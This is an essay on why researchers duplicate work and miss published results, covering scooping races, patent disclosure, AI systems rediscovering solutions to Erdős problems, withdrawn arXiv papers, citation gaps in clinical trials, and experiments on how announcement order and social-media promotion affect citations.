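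Small fields can avoid duplicating work more easily if their members trust each other. Hill and Stein write that the small community of early crystallographers had an honour system that discouraged people from taking up projects they knew a colleague had started. The system broke down as the field became larger and more competitive.

Fear of losing a race can also make researchers hide their work, which makes races harder to avoid. Hong and Walsh (2008), in *For Money or Glory?*, compared Hagstrom's survey with a similar one from 1998 and found that scientists had become more secretive. Only 13% of experimental biologists in 1998 felt safe discussing their current research with everyone doing similar work. Of the factors Hong and Walsh examined, including patents and industry funding, worry about being scooped was most strongly associated with secrecy. If structural biologists overestimate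 this risk as badly as Hill and Stein's survey suggests, some of the secrecy is a response to an exaggerated danger.

### What happens when disclosure changes

If teams duplicate each other's work because they don't know about it, earlier disclosure should reduce duplication. A change in US patent rules provides a test. The patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted a patent, which could take years, but in 2000 it began to publish most of them after 18 months. Clancy reports that Lück and colleagues compared applications from just before and just after the change. They found that earlier publication led to 5 to 15% fewer later applications with claims that conflicted with a pending one.

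So some inventors had been duplicating work because they couldn't see it, but most of the conflicts remained. Ignorance may still explain more than 5 to 15% of duplication. Applications were still secret for 18 months, which is long enough for a rival to finish. After that, inventors still had to find and read them, and Clancy notes that searching patents is difficult. Some of the conflicts also weren't independent inventions, because applicants often claim more than they expect to get, or adapt a patent they already know about.

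The First World War is a test in the opposite direction, since it cut communication between scientists who had previously shared a literature. Clancy summarises a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, which reports that journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and that international conferences including both sides largely stopped. The share of citations that went to the other side's recent work fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike every year until the war ended, and didn't fully converge afterwards. This suggests that losing contact did not lead the two sides to duplicate more of each other's research.

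Similar titles are only a rough sign of similar research, and some of the drift may have occurred because governments wanted different things from their scientists. Still, the result is a useful reminder that researchers who read the same papers learn what others have already done, but also get the same ideas about what to do next. When communication stops, they lose both the warning against repeating work and a shared source of ideas.

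A longer separation also kept researchers from finding useful work, which a count of duplicate discoveries would miss. Clancy quotes from a study by Borjas and Doran of American and Soviet mathematics, which had developed partly in isolation during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stumped by a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in the United States who might know how to solve it. When contact became easier, he asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that people there had done a lot of work on such problems, which his American colleagues had not known about.

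For a small field, the patent study supports announcing specific results and projects early. The wartime study is a reason to doubt that every kind of added communication will reduce overlap. A newsletter listing projects already under way should help 100 groups spread out, but one naming the three most exciting problems may draw them to the same work.

### What duplication costs, and when it is waste

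The Leiden paper appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and had 39 citations after five years, while Irvine's appeared in *Science* and had 52. Across all the races they studied, Hill and Stein estimate that losing reduces a paper's citations by 21%, mostly because the paper ends up in a less prominent journal. About 85% of the losing projects were still published, and the losing papers received 44% of the two papers' combined citations. The structural biologists in the survey had expected a 59% citation penalty and a 67% chance of publication.

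Reputation also affects how citations are divided. When a well-known lab beat a little-known one, it received 65% of the citations, but a little-known lab that won received only 46%. The losing scientists' later work also received 20% fewer citations, or 34% fewer if they were early in their careers. Newcomers therefore have more to lose from an overlap than established researchers, and are probably less likely to hear about a rival project in time.

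These effects hurt the losing team, but science as a whole is no worse off when readers cite Irvine instead of Leiden. The field does lose the time that the second team could have spent on something else, often many months or years for a protein structure, and the citation figures don't measure that.

The field loses less if the second team finds out early, because the team can turn what would have been a duplicate into a somewhat different paper. Hill and Stein looked separately at teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. These teams took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that had already deposited. They tended to include more structures, wrote more about what the protein does, and more often used a technique that can draw on the published structure. Their papers still received 28% fewer citations than the winners', and the comparison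 leaves out teams that gave up.

A second result is also useful as a check on the first. The Leiden team compared the two structures and found the proteins in essentially the same position. The Irvine team had chemically linked the proteins to get its structure, while the Leiden team had relied partly on nuclear magnetic resonance, so their agreement makes it less likely that either method distorted the result. Merton lists confirmation among the benefits of multiple discoveries, though he concedes that scientists have sometimes reached the same error independently. That risk is greatest when they share a method, which is common in work on protein structures because X-ray crystallography accounts for 91% of them.

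Confirmation of this kind requires evidence that the second team worked independently. Hill and Stein cite the economists Dasgupta and David, who argue that a team publishing second can't normally prove it would have succeeded without seeing the first paper. The Protein Data Bank solves this problem with confidential, dated deposits. A small field could do the same with little more than a dated file.

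Readers also have to know that both results exist. Only a third of the losing papers in Hill and Stein's sample cite the winner. The share is under 14% for papers that came out less than a month apart, probably because there was no time to add a reference. But it is still only 64% when the gap is more than eight months.

Merton's main argument for duplication concerns problems that a single team might fail to solve. Suppose each team has a 40% chance of solving a hard problem. With three independent teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78%, and a fourth raises it to 87%. If each team instead has a 95% chance, a second adds less than five percentage points. Merton concludes that duplication may well be wasteful for routine problems but not for basic ones. He warned funders that supporting only one team per problem could reduce the chance that anyone solves it. He also thought that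 a second discovery makes scientists more likely to notice a result, since they have often ignored published results until someone found them again.

In the example with 1,000 questions, 100 groups cover about 95, so only about five groups are surplus even though 9% of groups overlap with another. With 50 questions, the groups cover about 43, leaving 57 groups surplus and seven questions with nobody working on them. Some of those 57 are a sensible precaution if the questions are hard, but they are mostly waste if the questions are routine and the groups would have moved to one of the seven had they known.

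## Published work that goes unfound or uncited

Publishing a result doesn't ensure that the people who need it will find it. In 1986 Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress reduces blood flow to the fingers and toes. He ran no experiments and got the idea by going through the titles of published papers, as *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* recounts.

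*EpiphaNet*, which describes a program for finding such links, gives the steps in the argument. A few papers on Raynaud's reported that patients' blood was unusually viscous and their red cells less flexible than normal. Other papers, whose titles did not mention Raynaud's, reported that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. Both findings had been published, but researchers studying Raynaud's and those studying fish oil did not cite each other.

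Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge". According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, he found other overlooked links in the same way, including one between magnesium and migraine.

A Raynaud's specialist could have looked up the fish oil papers but had no reason to, and trying every possible link would have taken far too long. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a computer search that listed everything indirectly linked to Raynaud's and ranked it by the number of shared connections. Fish oil came 1,025th. In a similar search for migraine, magnesium came 166th. A more elaborate measure ranked both lower. Swanson hadn't worked through an open-ended list like this, so the ranks aren't a test of his method, but they give an idea of how many other candidates a specialist would have had to consider.

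Swanson's examples, like the famous cases of simultaneous discovery, show that something happens but not how often. Cases are easier to count when someone has written down an exact question and a published paper answers it completely. A set of such cases has recently come to light in mathematics.

### Open problems that already had answers

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions, scattered across more than a thousand papers and many letters. In 2023 another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, began collecting them on a website because he found it hard to keep track of which had been solved. The site marks each problem as solved or open, where "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one.

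In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University came across Problem 339 on the site and thought it looked too easy to be open. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that he would once have searched Google, but this time he asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference. The problem comes from a 100-page paper that lists many other problems and has about 700 citations, so forward chaining would have meant going through hundreds of papers, mostly about other problems. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first attempt, from a screenshot of the problem's web page.

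Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used the model to find published solutions to nine more open problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an AI agent built for mathematical research, on the 700 problems that the site still marked as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia's own checker passed 212 of its answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians found 12 of these too ambiguous to grade, 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But 50 of the 63 answered a misreading of the question, often a trivial one, leaving 13 that answered the intended question.

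Eight of the 13 problems already had published solutions. Aletheia found five of these in the literature. It solved the other three problems itself, and people only later found the earlier solutions. The remaining five results appeared to be new, though three were only partial solutions.

Checking whether the answers were new, and whether they addressed the question Erdős had meant to ask, took longer than checking the proofs. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five as the team and outside experts found earlier work, and none of the drop came from mistakes in the proofs. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* later reported four new solutions and nine old ones, presumably because another earlier proof had turned up.

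The old solutions had gone unnoticed for different reasons. The table draws on *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* for problems 515, 750 and 1043, and on Feng and colleagues for the others.

| Problem | Where the answer was | Why it was hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| 515 | A 1984 paper that proves something more general | It uses other terms and mentions neither Erdős nor the problem |
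| 750 (in part) | A 1982 paper on a slightly different question | The reader has to add an easy step of reasoning |
| 1043 | A 1961 paper that relies on a 1959 paper in German | The answer is a brief comment between two theorems |
| 1089 | An offhand remark in a 1981 paper | Its authors seem not to have known that they had solved an Erdős problem |
| 707 | An example in a 1947 paper | It appeared decades before Erdős posed the problem, so it can't cite him |
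| 397 | A 2012 selection test for the Chinese olympiad team | Few people would look for it there |

A good index helps little if the people who write its entries overlook the same passage as everyone else. MathSciNet covers the 1961 paper that contains the solution to Problem 1043, but its review doesn't mention the solution. The researchers who solved Problem 1089 apparently didn't know that the problem existed, so they couldn't have told anyone that they had solved it.

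Mathematicians can also forget their own work. In early 2026, eleven of them tested AI systems on problems from their unpublished research. A partial proof of one problem, set by Martin Hairer, soon surfaced online. It was on an old copy of his own website that he had overlooked in a public archive.

### Asking for a proof and asking for a reference

An AI system can rediscover a published result even when it is able to find the paper. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that they had been curious about for years. After several wrong arguments, the model found an elegant proof of half of the answer, and they worked out the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the full answer nearly three years earlier, including the same proof that GPT-5 had found.

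The researchers first asked GPT-5 Pro for a solution, and it gave one without citing its source. When they later asked whether it knew anything about the question, it gave the answer and cited Alon's paper. They already knew about the paper by then, so this doesn't show whether they would otherwise have thought to ask that way.

Feng and colleagues use "subconscious plagiarism" for the risk that a model may reproduce something from its training data without attribution. They found no sign of direct copying in the logs of Aletheia's reasoning for the three rediscovered solutions, but they couldn't rule out that it had absorbed the solutions during training. Human mathematicians who read widely have the same problem to some extent. When someone produces a published result without citing it, it can be hard to tell whether they found it independently or half-remembered it.

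Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, soon made the same mistake in public. On Christmas morning 2025, he posted an AI-generated solution to Problem 333, believing it was the first time an AI system had, entirely by itself, solved a problem that no human had solved. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto wrote that this was the second time he had been caught out, and asked the site's members to put more effort into searching the literature.

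By then Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others had begun to post their failed searches, noting the problems for which GPT-5 and similar models had found no published solution. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* calls this a "soft certificate" that the answer probably isn't in print. A small field could do the same for very little money. Without such a record, everyone who wonders about a question has to repeat the search, and nobody can tell whether others have looked for an answer or merely assumed the question is open.

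By early 2026, AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly by finding old solutions. By August, the site listed 565 problems as solved and 652 as open. AI systems had also begun to settle harder problems that had no earlier solution. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known 1946 claim about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane.

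### Why the settled problems aren't a random sample

Eight of the 13 problems that Aletheia settled, or 62%, already had published solutions. That figure is not a good estimate for open problems in general or for mathematicians' own results. Feng and colleagues write that human results are very rarely redundant in this way. They think AI-generated solutions to Erdős problems are redundant so often because the solutions are so simple that nobody would notice them if a human had found them. They consider it highly plausible that people also found the apparently new solutions years ago and never bothered to publish them.

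In notes summarised in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, Tao says that Erdős problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that many of the easier ones have never been seriously studied. A problem that stayed open for 50 years may have had no one working on it for most of that time.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can distort the share. Suppose that 100 of the 700 problems are easy and that half of these have published solutions. The other 600 are hard, and 1% of them have published solutions. Then 56 of the 700, or 8%, have published solutions. But if an AI system can settle only easy problems, half of those it settles will already have published solutions.

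Every problem the site marked as open had already been through at least one failed search, so any published solutions that remained were hard to find. A list of questions whose solutions nobody had looked for would include many that could be answered with an easy search.

Of the full set of 700 problems, at least eight, or just over 1%, had published solutions that the site's users had missed. The number among the other 687 is unknown, because Aletheia could have missed solutions too. A figure like this would be even harder to get for an immature field. Even in mathematics, where statements are unusually precise, 50 of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers came from misread or badly stated problems.

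### Papers withdrawn because the result was known

Authors sometimes discover after posting a paper that someone else had already proved their result. arXiv lets them withdraw the paper and leave a comment explaining why. The WithdrarXiv dataset (Rao, Young and colleagues, 2024) contains the comments on more than 14,000 papers withdrawn up to September 2024. One author wrote that the paper was a corollary of a well-known result. Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026) report in *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* that 2.5% of the withdrawals in this dataset happened because the results were already in the literature, which would be about 350 papers.

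The figure depends on how GPT-4 sorted the comments. Rao and colleagues had it sort them into ten categories and compared a sample of 1,620 with labels they had assigned by hand. GPT-4 scored 0.96 overall, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.75 for papers that their authors considered "not novel". It probably confused these with papers "subsumed by another publication", a category meant for work that has gone into another paper, often by the same author. If a tenth of the 2,843 papers in that category actually repeated someone else's result, the count of 350 would rise to about 630.

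Even 630 would be a tiny share of the roughly 2.5 million papers on arXiv, and the count of 350 is about one in 7,000. In structural biology, about 3% of projects lose a race to another team. Rediscovering an old result is different from losing a race, but it seems unlikely to be 200 times rarer.

The withdrawal figure is better understood as a lower bound, because a duplicate is counted only if someone notices the earlier result, the author hears about it, the author withdraws the paper, and the withdrawal comment gives the reason. It would often be easier for the author to add a reference, rewrite the introduction or do nothing. As an illustration, if half of the duplicates passed each of these four steps, only one in sixteen would be counted, and 350 withdrawals would correspond to 5,600 duplicates. Nobody knows the real proportions. The count probably misses the largest share of duplicates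 when the earlier work is most obscure, because those duplicates are the least likely to be noticed.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Porto (2026) looked at which earlier results the withdrawn papers had repeated. He searched the comments on about 2,600 withdrawn mathematics papers for phrases such as "result was already known" and found 33 likely duplicates (1.3%). This is about half the share in the larger dataset, perhaps because a fixed list of phrases misses comments worded differently. He could process 26 of the 33, and the comments on 12 of these identified the earlier work.

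Most of the 12 earlier works dated from before 1991, when arXiv began. One paper from 2016 had repeated a result that Hardy and Littlewood proved around 1928. Porto then looked for the 12 works by name in two large indexes of theorems, one drawn mainly from arXiv and the other from journals going back to 1826. Neither index contained any of them, so a better search method would not have helped.

Twelve works are too few to give a reliable proportion, and their age has more than one possible explanation. Porto thinks people who unknowingly prove a known result tend to repeat old, established ones. But authors may be better at finding recent duplicates before they post, which would leave mostly old ones. Readers may also be more likely to recognise a result by Hardy and Littlewood than one from an obscure preprint, and so to tell the author about it.

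Much of this wouldn't apply to a small new field. Nearly all of its own literature is recent and online, so the pre-1991 gap would mainly affect results it borrows from older neighbouring fields. Its own gaps are more likely to be in grey literature.

### Three causes of a missing citation

Researchers may not cite earlier work because they don't know it exists, don't recognise that it is relevant, or know it is relevant and leave it out anyway. Better alerts and clearer abstracts do little in the third case, where a demanding reviewer is probably more useful.

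The best-known measurements come from medicine, where missing earlier work can harm patients. In *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research in reports* (2011), Robinson and Goodman used 227 meta-analyses, which combine the results of all the trials on a question, to list the earlier trials that each of 1,523 trials could have cited. They left out earlier trials published within the previous year, which researchers might not have had time to see.

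The median trial report cited 21% of the earlier trials. Among reports with at least five earlier trials to cite, 23% cited none of them and another 23% cited only one. According to *Citing the innovative work of the original inventors*, a later study by Sawin and Robinson also found that reports cited about a quarter of the earlier trials.

Robinson and Goodman couldn't determine why the citations were missing. Kent Anderson, a publisher who criticised the study on The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), argued that much of the gap could be a matter of style. Trial reports conventionally mention a few predecessors, and many journals limit the number of references, including the one that published the study, which had a limit of 75. Anderson also pointed out that Robinson and Goodman could have asked the trials' authors, many of whom were still alive.

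The study found that the median number of earlier trials cited was two, however many there were to cite, which supports him. If researchers had a 40% chance of knowing about each earlier trial, they would cite about two out of five but eight out of twenty. A median that stays at two looks more like a habit of citing a couple of examples.

But authors who know the whole literature and have room for two examples would presumably choose the biggest trials, and the cited trials were not much bigger than the others. They made up 21% of the earlier trials and contained a median of 24% of the earlier participants. This fits better with authors citing the two trials they happened to know about.

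Some authors also claimed that theirs was the first trial on the question. When false, such a claim is better evidence than a missing reference that the author didn't know about earlier trials, because an author who knew about them might leave them out to save space but would have to be dishonest to say they don't exist. The author may also have seen an earlier trial and considered it too different to count. According to Anderson, these claims were more common in reports that cited few earlier trials, but they occurred even among the 20% of reports that cited the most.

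*Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021* (2023) examined 4,003 trials published after a systematic review of their question had been available for about two years. Around 40% cited no earlier systematic review. Limits on space can't easily explain this, because one reference to a review covers the whole literature.

Robinson and Goodman acknowledged that researchers might have considered earlier trials when designing a new one but left them out of the final report. Trial protocols, the detailed plans researchers write before a trial begins, offer a way to check. Sheng examined 101 protocols in *Completeness of clinical evidence citation in trial protocols*. Of the 51 that had a published trial to cite, 12 (24%) cited none. Of the 52 with a relevant trial still in progress, 24 cited none. No protocol described a systematic search for earlier evidence.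 So citations are sometimes missing before researchers write the final report, although the researchers may have read more than they cited in the protocol.

Other kinds of evidence could help to separate the three causes.

| Cause | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The author claims to be first, or spends months repeating the work | The author cites the missing work in another paper |
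| Failure to recognise | The author had read the work, and agrees that it is relevant once someone explains why | An earlier draft or talk describes the connection |
| Neglect | The grant application cites the work and the article doesn't | The author changes plans on hearing about the work |

The most direct method would be to show authors the works they didn't cite and ask whether they knew about each one. Their answers would be imperfect, since few people want to admit that they knew about a rival's paper and ignored it. A field of a hundred people could do this in a few weeks, while a sample of medical trials would involve thousands of authors, many of whom have moved or died. It would help to ask soon after publication, before authors forget which papers they read.

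A few cases fall between the categories. One reader who commented on Anderson's article recalled a respected scientist's advice to search the earlier literature, but not too hard. Someone who follows this advice chooses to miss some earlier work, so better search tools won't help. Another commenter argued that it can be best to leave out a paper one distrusts, because explaining the suspicion takes space and may be unfair. Others pointed out that physicists no longer cite Newton. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation", and it doesn't mean anyone failed to find Newton's work.

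Whatever the cause, missing citations make it harder for the next reader to find relevant work. In *Citation networks of related trials are often disconnected*, Robinson, Dunn and colleagues (2014) followed the citations within 259 sets of trials, each set addressing one clinical question. In 46% of the sets, a reader could start from any trial and reach all the others by following citations in both directions. The other 54% contained at least two groups with no citations between them, so a reader who relied on citations between trials could find only the group where she started. In 4% of the sets, there were ten or more such groups.

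The median set had only seven trials, so disconnected groups occur even in very small literatures. That counts against Bates's conjecture that browsing and following citations will usually find everything in a small new literature. The test was severe because Robinson and colleagues counted only citations between trials, while a reader could also move between groups through reviews and other papers that cite both. Sets with more trials also had more disconnected groups, so a literature doesn't necessarily become better connected as it grows.

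### When one idea has two names

When authors use different names for the same idea, keyword search and chaining can both miss relevant papers. Cave biologists call an animal that can live only in caves a "troglobite", but another author might write "obligate cave-dweller". Suppose five relevant papers use the first term and five use the second. A search for "troglobite" finds the first five. Following their references turns up few of the other five, because their authors probably searched for "troglobite" too and so cite mostly each other.

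A single paper that cites both groups would lead her to the other five if she came across it and followed the right reference.

Problem 515 on the Erdős site and the 1984 paper that answers it use very different terms. The problem is about *entire functions*, which have a complex derivative at every point of the complex plane. It is whether every entire function *f* that isn't a polynomial has a path to infinity along which the integral of |*f*| to the power −λ is finite for every positive λ. The paper is about integrals of *e* to the power −*F*, where *F* is a *subharmonic* function, one whose value at the centre of a circle is never more than its average around the circle. If *F* is λ times the logarithm of |*f*|, the two integrals are the same. This *F* is subharmonic whenever *f* is entire, so the paper's result covers the problem.

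A search for the problem's wording would probably have missed the paper. A mathematician who opened it would still have needed to make the substitution and then check a technical point, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity wherever *f* is zero and some definitions of "subharmonic" don't allow this. A survey of the subject mentions the connection on page 27 of 256, but GPT-5 found that survey only after it had found the 1984 paper.

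Guruswami and Gopalan's work may be a similar case. They called the codes they studied "clique-avoiding codes", whereas Alon's paper is titled *Graph-Codes*. Someone searching for their term could easily have missed his paper, although nobody has established that this is why the two researchers didn't know about his result.

The biologists Alejandro Martínez and Stefano Mammola studied how specialised terms affect citations in cave science. They chose the field partly because it attracts anthropologists, geologists, zoologists and ecologists, who each bring their own terms, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Davidson College's *Jargon in Science*. They measured how much jargon appeared in the titles and abstracts of 21,486 papers. Papers with a higher proportion of jargon received fewer citations, according to Daily Nous' *Jargon & Citation in Philosophy* (2021).

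Cave science is specialised, but its literature of more than 21,000 papers is much larger than a field of a hundred people would produce. It is a better example of a field with several competing vocabularies, which is a feature of immature fields, than of a small field.

Martínez and Mammola concluded that specialised terminology reduces citations. People may not find a paper that is full of jargon, may find it but not realise it is relevant, or may understand it but prefer to cite something easier to read. But jargon and low citation counts could also be correlated without one causing the other. A paper on the anatomy of one family of cave beetles needs more technical terms than a paper on cave conservation, and fewer people have a reason to cite it. Researchers could test whether jargon has an effect by writing a technical and a plain version of the abstract for similar papers and recording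 how often people find and open each version.

*Title, abstract and keywords*, a guide for authors, recommends using the most common terms in the related literature and looking through similar papers to find them. This is good advice in a mature field, but an immature one may have no most common term, or the most common one may be the term used by whichever group publishes most. An author can instead put all the competing names in the abstract, which adds a few words and makes the paper appear in searches for any of them. If the author also cites a paper from each group, readers can follow the references from one group's work to the other's. But authors can only include the names they have come across, so two groups that have never heard of each other will each leave out the other's term.

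## Experiments on announcement lists, newsletters and social media

Research papers that newspapers cover receive more citations afterward. Journalists may be good at picking important papers, or scientists may read the news and cite what they find there. One newspaper kept preparing stories during a strike that stopped its distribution, so its archive shows which papers it would have covered (Haque and Ginsparg, 2009). Those papers didn't get the extra citations that covered papers received at other times, so publicity itself seems to have made a difference.

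*Twitter Predicts Citation Rates of Ecological Research* covers 1,599 articles and reports that those with more tweets received more citations, even after allowing for their age. But here too, people may tweet about and cite the same papers because those papers are better. To find out whether attention causes citations, researchers need papers to get more or less attention for reasons unrelated to their quality.

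### The top of arXiv's daily list

Each weekday, arXiv announces new papers by email and on a web page. In the early 2000s it listed them roughly in the order it received them, so a paper submitted just after the 4 p.m. deadline appeared at the top of the next day's list. The astrophysics list averaged 30 papers with full abstracts, and only the first two fitted on a screen. Haque and Ginsparg examined 23,165 astrophysics papers announced between 2002 and 2004. The median citation count was 83% higher for papers listed first than for papers further down, although each list's order lasted only one day and they counted the citations years later.

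Many authors were trying to be first on the list. The submission rate in the first ten minutes after the deadline was at least five times the rate at any time outside the first half hour. If authors did this mainly with their best papers, the papers listed first would have more citations even if the order made no difference to readers.

Haque and Ginsparg used submission times to infer whether authors were trying to be listed first. They treated papers that arrived within ten minutes of the deadline as deliberate attempts, assumed that authors who submitted more than 30 minutes after the deadline didn't care about position, and left out the papers in between. On 147 of 777 days, a paper from an indifferent author came first anyway, because nobody had submitted early or an administrator had removed an earlier paper from the list. These papers had a median citation count 44% higher than papers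 further down the list.

Papers whose authors aimed for the top had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for papers whose authors were indifferent to position. So the 83% combines the effect of position with authors' fairly good judgement of their own work.

Position also mattered in shorter lists. The lists for high-energy physics theory and phenomenology averaged 13 and 16 papers a day. Papers that were listed first by accident had median citation counts 38% and 71% higher, respectively, than papers further down.

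Which papers are listed first by accident is not quite random, because it depends on who submits at a given hour. The follow-up, *Last but not Least* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2010), gives median citations by region. Among theory papers from North America, those listed first by accident had a median of 12 citations and those in the middle of the list had 11. Among theory papers from Europe, where the deadline fell late in the evening, the medians were 12 and 8. Some of the apparent effect of position on theory papers may therefore come from differences between Europeans who submit late at night and those who submit during the day. Among phenomenology papers, the gap was large for both regions, so this explanation is less likely there.

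The main purpose of the follow-up was to study papers near the end of the list. A second arXiv page shows the titles and authors of the past five days' papers with the newest at the top, so its readers see each day's list in reverse. In both areas of high-energy physics, papers near the end of the list had more citations than those in the middle. In phenomenology, papers that came first or last, apparently without their authors trying for those positions, had a median of 12 citations, twice the median for papers in the middle.

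Readers of the reversed page can't easily account for all of this. They made up less than a fifth of web readers in these two areas, and even more people read the email, which used the standard order. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that some readers' attention lapses in the middle of a list and returns when they can see the end. Readers of the reversed page may account for more of the effect in mathematics and computer science, where they made up about 75% and 85% of web readers.

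A longer list might also reduce the attention each paper gets. arXiv announces all weekend submissions in Monday's list, which is longer than the others. Sharma and Desai (2026) compared weekend and weekday submissions among 37,173 astronomy papers from six journals. Median citation counts were 12 to 26% lower for the weekend papers, although the difference was not significant in one journal.

The length of Monday's list probably doesn't explain most of that gap. For the journal with the most papers, weekend submissions had a median of 13 citations, but Monday's list as a whole had a median of 15, close to the 16 or 17 for other days. So the other papers in the longer list seem to have done about as well as usual. Perhaps different people submit at weekends, or perhaps weekend papers are cited less because they appear in the middle of the list, after those submitted on Friday afternoon and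 before those from Monday morning. Sharma and Desai suggest comparing Friday-afternoon papers with weekend papers in the same list. That would hold the length constant but not the position, and the Friday group would include authors aiming for the top of the list.

### Economists and their weekly emails

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, sends out a weekly email of new working papers. Staff check each paper for things like funding disclosures, and the paper gets the next number when it passes. The email lists papers by number, so authors have almost no control over the order. In 2013 and 2014, the email listed about 20 papers a week and had more than 23,000 subscribers.

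Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2015), in *It's Good to be First*, found that the paper listed first in a weekly email received about 33% more views, 29% more downloads and 27% more citations than the others in that email. These figures are differences in logarithms, which somewhat understate the percentages, so 0.33 is an increase of about 39%. Papers by highly cited authors were no more likely than others to come first, and no one had ever asked the employee who compiled the list for a better place.

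Papers that took longer to pass the checks tended to appear earlier in the list. This could bias the result if famous authors are busier and slower to return forms. But when Feenberg and colleagues compared only papers submitted on the same day, being listed first increased views and downloads by at least as much. The evidence for an increase in citations is weaker. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 69%, and the effect was not significant in the smaller comparisons they used as checks.

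If readers looked at every title in the email before choosing, the order would not affect their choices. If they got tired, or stopped once they had found enough papers, views would decline gradually down the list. Views did fall by about 1% with each place, but the first paper's advantage was much larger than a steady decline would produce. The last paper also did better than most, with about 10% more views and 17% more downloads.

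Feenberg and colleagues think skimming best explains this. On this account, readers start at the top, and by the time an email or a colleague interrupts them, they have looked closely only at the most prominent places on the list. Being first raised views by 25% in July and August, when academics may have fewer interruptions, and by 37% in the rest of the year. The effect was also larger in longer lists. But these differences are small compared with their margins of error, so skimming is plausible but not established.

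Expertise gave little protection. Among subscribers with university email addresses, the first paper still received about 27% more views.

New Economics Papers is closer to something a small field could run. It sends free alerts for separate subfields, such as health economics, and has more than 75,000 subscriptions in total. Software ranks the new papers by expected popularity, then a volunteer editor selects the relevant ones and usually reorders them.

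Harris, Novarese and Wilson (2018), in *Being in the Right Place*, randomised the order of papers in these alerts and tracked each user's downloads. The top paper still had an advantage, but a smaller one. In ordinary issues, then, the top paper gets some of its downloads because of the editor's judgement and some because of its position.

The bottom paper again did better than the one above it. An estimated 72% of users favoured both ends of the list, so the pattern doesn't come mainly from one group reading down and another reading up. When users downloaded several papers from one list, they went back and forth 27 to 30% of the time. Many people apparently reach the end and then return to something they passed.

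These alerts are too small to show much about citations. Feenberg and colleagues note that papers in an earlier sample from the service averaged five downloads each, compared with 195 for the NBER's papers. A study in a field of a hundred people would have the same problem.

### Trials of promotion on social media

Surveys disagree about how many researchers find papers through social media, but experimenters can easily randomise which papers someone promotes there. In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024), eleven scientists with an average of 15,000 followers each covered one life-science journal. Ten times per journal, a coordinator drew five recent papers at random. The scientist tweeted about one of them in their usual style, with a link and a picture, and did not tweet about the other four. This gave 110 tweeted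 papers and 440 controls.

Each tweet appeared on a screen about 3,000 times and led to 18 clicks on the link. In the five journals with download data, the tweeted papers had 3.9 times as many downloads as the controls on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as many the next day. After three years, the tweeted papers had 7% more citations in Web of Science and 12% more in Google Scholar, but neither difference was statistically significant.

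More followers didn't reliably mean more clicks. The scientist with the largest following, about 39,000 at the start, averaged two clicks per tweet, while another with a quarter as many followers averaged 54.

Medical journals have run several similar trials. *Does social media promotion influence citation counts?* (Schmidt, Theiler and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest follow-up, for a neurosurgery journal. Branch and colleagues summarise the other trials in the table, which gives the results as first reported.

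| Journals | Papers promoted and not promoted | Promotion | Citations of promoted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 110 and 440 | One tweet by a scientist | 7% or 12% more after three years, not significant |
| Cardiology | 694 in total | A tweet and a day's free access | 12% more, significant |
| Thoracic surgery | 56 and 56 | Tweets from 13 accounts | Rose by 3.1 in a year, against 0.7 for the rest |
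| Headache research | 24 and 24 | Press releases, graphics and posts on many platforms | 11 to 19% more, significant in two of three indexes |
| Public health | 130 in total | The journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | 4.1 against 3.7 after two years, not significant |
| Neurosurgery | 89 and 88 | One tweet by the publisher | 22% fewer after 4.5 years, not significant |

The thoracic surgery trial reported by far the largest gain. Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, tried to check it, but writes in *Intention to Tweet* (2020) that the researchers wouldn't share their data and that he could find only 23 of the 56 tweets. He then rebuilt the dataset from a list of titles in an earlier publication. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *tweeting study yields no benefit* (2020), the list included 16 editorials, although the trial was supposed to cover only original research. After about 2.4 years,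 the tweeted papers averaged 5.5 citations and the others 4.9, not a significant difference. The researchers stand by their results, but a gain that large should still have been visible a year later, since citations accumulate.

The problem with the cardiology trial was its use of Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of citation counts equals their mean. Real counts vary far more, because a few papers receive a great many citations. Among the control papers in the neurosurgery trial, for example, the variance was about 29 times the mean. Poisson regression therefore makes the result look much more precise than it is.

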